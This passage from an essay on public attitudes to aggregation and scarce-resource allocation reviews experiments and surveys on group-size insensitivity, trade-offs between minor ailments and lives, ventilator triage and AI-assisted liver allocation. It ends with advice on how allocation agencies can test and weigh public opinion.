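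*Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016), a summary by the researchers, describes a game in which each unit the decider provided gave 1 to the decider and 1 to the receiver and took 1 from each payer. With 32 payers, deciders provided 5.6 units on average, so the decider and receiver together gained 11.2 while the payers lost 179.2. Deciders provided less with four payers than with one, but adding payers beyond four made almost no difference.

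An earlier version of the study, *Us and Them* (2014), gives more detail about a similar experiment with 383 students in Munich and groups of 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers. If the decider provided $x$ units, from 0 to 10, the payoffs in tokens were

$$\pi_D = 15 + ax, \qquad \pi_R = 5 + bx, \qquad \pi_P = 15 - cx$$

for the decider, the receiver and each payer. The values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ changed from game to game. Every student made choices as the decider, and a draw then assigned the roles and picked one game to pay out, at half a euro per token. When both the decider and the receiver gained from the good, students provided 5.83 units with six payers and 5.68 with forty. With forty payers, the average choice cost the group as a whole 216 tokens, or €108.

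Selfishness could explain that result, so the researchers also ran games in which only the receiver gained. In these games, a student who cared only about their own money had no reason to provide or withhold anything. Maximin was harder to rule out. Suppose the receiver starts with 5 tokens and each payer with 15, and each unit gives the receiver one token and takes one from each payer. The receiver catches up with the payers at five units, because $5 + 5 = 15 - 5$, so a maximin decider provides five units whether there is one payer or forty.

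To separate the motives, Schumacher and colleagues sorted students by how they had divided money with the receiver when no payer was affected. They classed 60.6% as mainly selfish, 31.5% as maximin types and 7.9% as efficiency types, who try to maximize the total. The table shows how many units each type provided when only the receiver gained.

| Number of payers | Selfish types | Maximin types | Efficiency types |
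|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.88 | 5.00 | 5.63 |
| 3 | 3.52 | 3.69 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.32 | 4.42 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 2.94 | 4.61 | 1.60 |

The maximin types behaved much as expected. The selfish types were more surprising, because they provided almost three units even though they could have spared forty people a loss without losing anything themselves.

The 2017 study added games in which only the decider gained, so that concern for the poor receiver could not explain the choices. About 40% of deciders were insensitive to group size in these games without being completely selfish. A similar share, neither completely selfish nor concerned only with equality, were insensitive when only the receiver gained. Schumacher and colleagues conclude that about 65% were insensitive in at least one of these ways, and Goethe University Frankfurt's *One, two, many* (2016) gave the figure as "up to two thirds". That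 total looks too high, because two unrelated groups of 40% would together make up 64% of deciders, and the researchers report a correlation of 0.63 between the two kinds of insensitivity. With that much overlap, the total should be nearer half.

The 2014 version includes a formula for the average decider, who keeps adding units until

$$\alpha a\,\pi_D^{\rho-1} + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,b\,\pi_R^{\rho-1} = W(n)\,c\,\pi_P^{\rho-1}.$$

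Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the decider's own payoff, $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes a token count for more when its owner has less, and $W(n)$ is the combined weight on all $n$ payers. If deciders cared about each payer as much as about the receiver, $W(40)$ would be forty times $W(1)$. To fit the data, $W$ must rise between one payer and three and then stay almost flat.

One explanation is that people judge by what happens to a typical member of the group. Someone who does this will also think a fixed loss matters less the more people share it, so a large harm seems negligible when an agency spreads it across many people. Schumacher and colleagues suggest that the same person may therefore give to a beggar and cheat on taxes, or that a doctor may order an expensive, inessential treatment only when an insurer pays.

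The students had enough information, since the screen showed the group's total payoff for each choice, but each student saw only one group size. In a 2007 experiment by the economist James Andreoni, people made choices for groups of several sizes. By his estimate, giving something to each of forty people was worth about twelve times as much to the giver as giving it to one person. That is far less than forty times, but it suggests that people take more account of numbers when they can compare them.

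### How many minor ailments outweigh a life

Health researchers use person trade-off questions, which ask how many people with a mild condition a programme would have to cure to match curing a few people with a severe one. In 1996 the physician Peter Ubel and colleagues put such questions to 42 students. About 36% answered that curing any number of hand cysts could not equal saving ten people from fatal appendicitis, but that curing enough benign brain tumours could. The tumours caused frequent and often debilitating headaches. These answers fit limited aggregation, but not a plain sum or maximin.

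The sample was tiny, and participants judged the size of the benefit, not what should be done. Someone could think that curing a billion cysts does more good in total than saving ten lives and still think it wrong to let the ten people die.

Laura Damschroder and colleagues questioned 827 Americans in a study published in 2007. Given a choice between curing ten people of quadriplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) and curing a million people of paralysis in one foot, 40% chose the ten. Only 7% chose the ten when the million had paraplegia (paralysis of the legs). Of those who always chose the ten, 59% said that no number of people would change their minds. If that share was the same for both questions, about a fifth of respondents thought that enough cases of paraplegia could outweigh ten cases of quadriplegia, but that no number of cases of foot paralysis could.

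Fleurbaey and Tungodden, who proved the theorem about the two tyrannies, worked with the economist Frank Cowell to survey people about the dilemma. In early results that Schumacher and colleagues cite, about half of respondents said that a poor person should not lose £1 even if any number of rich people each gained £100. These respondents reject minimal aggregation, the axiom that other people's gains must sometimes outweigh one person's tiny loss. In the published study of 642 British and Norwegian students, a third would take £1 from every rich person to give one poor person a large gain, but did not want the poorest person always to have priority. Since £1 hardly matters to a rich person, that figure may overstate support for ignoring losses people would notice.

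The most direct test of limited aggregation is *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023), a survey of 389 people chosen to represent the British population. The researchers were surprised that 44% of respondents did not always put the more severe condition first, even when both groups were the same size. Every rule in common use would put it first in that case, because the people with the more severe condition are worse off and have more to gain.

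Among the other 56%, one fifth gave answers that fit unlimited adding (about 11% of all respondents), and more than half gave answers that fit limited aggregation (somewhat more than 28% of all respondents). Luptakova and Voorhoeve are right that public support for the usual rules can't be taken for granted, but most respondents did not give answers that clearly favoured limited aggregation either.

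When people give a fatal illness and a moderate one equal priority, it is hard to tell why. They may believe that everyone in need has an equal right to treatment, or they may dislike having to choose. An agency could base a rule on that belief, but not on a reluctance to choose.

Suppose an ailment lasts from age 20 to 80 and makes each year only a thousandth worse than a year in full health. If health losses are added without limit, a thousand cases equal the death of a healthy 20-year-old who would otherwise have lived to 80. Under weights proposed in Norway, which triple the value of health gains for people with the largest burdens, it would take three thousand cases. The Dutch Institute for Healthcare instead uses a cut-off, under which money that could save lives cannot go to treating an ailment unless it takes away at least a tenth of each year's health. The ailment in the example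 would have to be a hundred times worse to qualify.

People who give answers like these may be misjudging a large number rather than applying a principle about which claims are relevant. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Daniel Västfjäll suggested that people may feel little difference between saving 87 people and saving 88. If the felt value of curing more cysts approaches a ceiling, and ten lives feel more valuable than that ceiling, then no number of cysts will seem enough. Studies of how people picture numbers don't support this explanation by themselves, because they suggest a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling. The Munich students, whose concern for payers levelled off after three, give it some support.

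The two explanations lead to different predictions when everyone faces the same harm. A believer in limited aggregation thinks saving two thousand lives is twice as important as saving one thousand, because all the claims are equally strong. Someone whose feelings have reached a ceiling will see little difference between the two. A survey could therefore check whether the people who refuse to add up headaches also give little weight to additional lives.

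### Fewer lives saved, but a test for everyone

People may also disagree about what to count. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis in a setting of budget constraints*, Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996) described two colon-cancer tests to people called for jury service, to medical ethicists and to specialists in medical decisions, and asked which test they would choose. For the same money, a hospital system could give a cheap test to everyone and save 1,000 lives, or give a better test to half the population and save 1,100. Fifty-six percent of the jurors, 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the decision experts chose the cheap test for everyone. Most who chose it said they did so because it was fairer.

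Counting people can support either option, because one tests more people and the other saves more lives. Giving up a hundred lives for wider access is hard to defend if a fair lottery decides who gets the better test. In a population of a million, each person's chance of being saved would be 0.11% with the lottery and 0.10% with the cheap test. Before the draw, everyone would have a better chance under the option that most jurors rejected, so Harsanyi's Pareto condition would require the lottery.

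The jurors had a better case if they doubted the draw would be fair. In real health systems, the people who get the better test are often those who live near a good hospital. Anyone who chose the cheap test for that reason was objecting to how officials would decide who got the better one, and might have accepted a lottery they trusted.

### Choosing who gets the ventilator

During the first wave of COVID-19, Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues asked 763 people in Britain to imagine they were doctors with one ventilator and two patients (*Which factors should be included in triage?*, 2020). Respondents could choose either patient or toss a coin. In most cases the patients differed in only one respect.

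| How the patients differed | Share choosing the patient | Share tossing a coin when the difference was tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 72–93% chose the higher | about half (51% against 49%) |
| Life expectancy | 78–83% chose the longer | 55% (15 years against 14) |
| Age, with equal survival chances and life expectancy | 71–79% chose the younger | 65% (71 against 72) |
| Length of treatment | 88–94% chose the shorter | not applicable |

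Preferring the better chance of survival or the shorter treatment saves more lives, and preferring the longer life expectancy saves more life-years. The result for age is different, because both patients stood to gain the same number of years. The most likely reason to prefer a 55-year-old to an 82-year-old is that the younger patient has lived fewer years. This reasoning gives priority to the worse off, judged over a person's whole life.

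Wilkinson and colleagues describe the public's approach as broadly utilitarian. The answers on survival and treatment time fit that description, but a utilitarian would have been indifferent on the age question and would not have tossed a coin between a 51% and a 49% chance. The coin tosses suggest something closer to limited aggregation, in which a slightly weaker claim to life still deserves a chance.

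A hospital can't learn from the survey how to trade off these factors. Leah, the 30-year-old in the triage example, had a lower chance of survival than Martin but many more years ahead of her. Most respondents would favour Martin for his chances, and Leah for her life expectancy and youth, but the survey had no question about which should count for more. In one of the few cases that set two factors against each other, 44% chose a less frail 82-year-old and 31% a frailer 66-year-old.

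Results from other surveys and public consultations are mixed. Participants in public meetings in Maryland and Texas favoured saving both lives and life-years, while those in Canadian town halls and a public consultation in Minnesota rejected life expectancy as a criterion. In a Swiss survey on organs, hospital beds and joint replacements, people preferred to treat the sickest first and thought lotteries very unfair. *General Public Preferences for Allocating Scarce Medical Resources During COVID-19* found that respondents of all ages favoured younger patients, but did not examine how prognosis affected this preference. In an American study that year, older people favoured the young only after imagining that they did not know which patient they would be.

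The wording of the question explains some of these differences. When Wesley Buckwalter and Andrew Peterson asked Americans about general policies in 2020, people supported both saving the most lives and treating the sickest first. The two policies conflict when the sickest patients are the least likely to survive. Wilkinson and colleagues suspect that some respondents assumed the sickest would benefit most. That mistake is harder to make when people choose between two patients whose chances of survival are stated.

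When people name the relevant factors themselves, they include some that most protocols leave out. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* reports the answers of 525 British people who were asked to list what should count. Having dependants was among the most common answers, along with age, general health, the prospect of recovery and the severity of symptoms. In the survey by Wilkinson and colleagues, 80% chose a patient with three young children over a similar patient with none. A rule that sums everyone's losses would include the children's loss, which a rule that counts only patients leaves out.

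### Letting AI allocate livers

A person might accept a rule but object to a machine applying it. *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports a pilot survey of 172 lay people in Britain. Using AI to allocate livers was acceptable to 69.2% of them, compared with 84.3% for AI in medicine generally. Most expected AI to be more consistent than people (89%) and less biased (82%). But 73.3% thought it would be worse at considering the details of a case, and 61.6% thought it would make health care less human.

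Respondents had 100 points to divide among five qualities of a decision-maker. They gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, the ability to explain decisions, and empathy. Even so, 87.2% wanted a transplant committee to be able to overrule the AI, a power Sarah Meredith's doctors did not have over the Transplant Benefit Score.

The researchers asked about AI without mentioning a human alternative because people in earlier studies usually preferred human decision-makers when all else was equal. The 69.2% therefore shows that most respondents could tolerate AI, not that they would choose it over a committee. The researchers put the margin of error at seven percentage points. Respondents probably knew little about how livers are allocated now.

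Most respondents wanted the same factors to count whether a committee or an AI made the decision, such as urgency, the chance of survival, life-years gained, youth, quality of life and alcohol use. Most did not want past or future crime, contribution to society, social disadvantage or gender to count. A majority therefore supported both need and benefit, but did not say how much of one to give up for the other. They were split on how to build the AI, with 40.7% preferring one that learns from past human decisions and 34.9% preferring one that people program with explicit goals.

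Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, reported further answers from the same 172 people. One randomly chosen group read about a patient whose immune system made the new liver twice as likely to fail. The other read about a patient whose new liver was twice as likely to fail because the patient would probably not take the medicine it required. The AI's prediction was right 90% of the time in both stories. In the first group, 91.9% accepted giving the patient lower priority, compared with 69.8% in the second.

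Many people evidently care why a transplant is likely to fail, whereas a rule that adds up expected life-years would treat the two patients alike. Respondents were more reluctant to penalise predicted behaviour than biology, the opposite of what we would expect if they were assigning blame. By contrast, heavy drinkers fared badly in the survey that Freedman and colleagues used to break ties between kidney patients. Part of the gap may arise because the AI relied on a genetic test in both versions of the story, and respondents may have doubted that such a test could show who will forget their pills.

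American views on allocating donor livers differ from the plan now under discussion in Britain. *Public Attitudes Toward Contemporary Issues in Liver Allocation* (O'Dell, 2019) found little support for ranking patients only by their risk of dying on the waiting list. It found strong support for getting the best results after transplant, keeping organs local, favouring American citizens and residents, and considering cost.

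Yet people who want the best results after transplant may not want that rule's consequences. In NHSBT's simulation, it led to about twice as many deaths or removals from the waiting list as ranking by need, and to fewer total years of life. American figures could differ, but respondents who saw numbers like these might well change their answers.

### Risks that look larger when more people share them

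Many policies spread a risk instead of a certain loss, and people tend to misjudge probabilities. They treat small ones as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2021), in *On Modeling Human Perceptions of Allocation Policies with Uncertain Outcomes*, worked out which ways of spreading a risk would appeal to people who think like this. Their model uses probability weighting, as Beckers and colleagues did. It takes a perceived probability such as

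$$w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\alpha}}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

and adds up $w(p)$ over everyone at risk. Suppose exactly one of a hundred people must suffer some harm. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the model gives these results:

| Who shares the risk | Chance for each | Perceived chance for each | Perceived total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two people | 50% | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Three people | 33% | 0.35 | 1.05 |
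| All one hundred | 1% | 0.12 | 11.7 |

Every row has one victim, but a coin toss between two people seems least bad. Heidari and colleagues prove that this holds for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A certain victim looks worse because people treat a 50% chance as less than half of a certainty. A lottery among all hundred looks worst because each person worries too much about a 1% risk.

They see a similar preference in the American military draft. Men could once be called up at any age from 18 to 26. The government later put 20-year-olds first in line and lowered a man's risk each year after that, which concentrated the risk on fewer men at a time.

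For benefits, the preference reverses. A small chance of something good also seems larger than it is, so when the benefit is scarce, a lottery open to everyone looks best. This may also explain the cancer-screening result. In a population of a million, the cheap test gives everyone a 0.1% chance of being saved, and the better test gives half of them a 0.22% chance. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the perceived total benefit of the cheap test is about 70% higher, although it saves a hundred fewer people.

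The model assumes that people add up perceived risks over the whole population, but the Munich students did not add in this way across payers. Someone who pictures one typical person at risk would compare 0.12 for the lottery with 0.43 for the coin toss, and would prefer to spread the risk as widely as possible. The model and the payer experiment can therefore lead to opposite conclusions. Heidari and colleagues did not survey anyone, and the policies they cite may have other causes, such as the army's wish for young recruits. They present the model as a description of how people may react and do not recommend that governments follow it.

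### Approving a rule and accepting its results

Almost all the survey answers in this section were hypothetical, and no respondent had to tell a family that someone else would get the ventilator. The payer experiment used real money, but its participants were students dividing tokens in an online game, and a doctor treating patients might behave differently.

People can also approve of every part of a rule and still reject its results. Oregon's first list drew on a survey of residents, and it still caused an outcry. An agency that wants to know whether people will accept a rule has to show them the list of who would get help.

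People's choices also depend on whether they act alone or vote on a policy. *Preferences for Giving Versus Preferences for Redistribution* (Mollerstrom, Strulov-Shlain and Taubinsky, 2021) compared groups of 4 and 200 people. People gave less voluntarily in the larger group, but their votes for redistribution within the group did not depend on its size. A single gift makes less difference among 200 people, whereas a vote changes what everyone contributes, so it can make sense to give less and vote the same way. An agency that asks citizens what they would do themselves may therefore misjudge which policy they want.

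### When the public ignores numbers

Designers have a practical reason to respect public opinion even when they think it mistaken. In the British pilot, 10.5% of respondents said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI helped to allocate livers. Some of them might not have donated anyway. But a 10% fall in donations would mean about 66 fewer liver transplants a year from brain-dead donors in Britain. The liver scheme prevents far fewer deaths and removals from the waiting list, 23 or so a year, so a modest loss of trust could undo its benefit.

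Agencies also have a democratic reason to consider public views, since they act in the public's name. Wilkinson and colleagues think public views should inform policy but not settle it, because people may misunderstand the facts or overlook a good argument. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* looks for policies that both the public and ethical theory support. Giving scarce ventilators to the patients most likely to survive is an easy example, since most of the public and several ethical theories favour it.

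Insensitivity to group size has much less support from theory. In the Munich game where only the receiver gained, each payer lost as much as the receiver gained. Forty such losses outweigh one gain under a headcount, a plain sum or a standard prioritarian rule, even though the receiver was poorer. Limited aggregation gives the same answer, because the payers' claims are nearly as strong as the receiver's. Only maximin supports taking the money, and many of the students who took it were not maximin types. A designer who copied the students' choices would be adopting an inattention to group size that few of them would be likely to defend.

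The refusal to let cysts outweigh a life may come from the same habit, but it also has a serious argument behind it, and a person can share it and still care about every additional life. Designers should take that view seriously rather than treat it as an arithmetical mistake.

An agency could test whether people would change their minds by showing them the same choice with three people bearing the loss and with forty, along with the total loss in each case. It could also show them what fifty such decisions would do to one household. If people change their minds, their new answer is better than their first. If most people still want to ignore the losses after seeing the totals, elected officials should decide whether to overrule them, because programmers have no mandate to do so.
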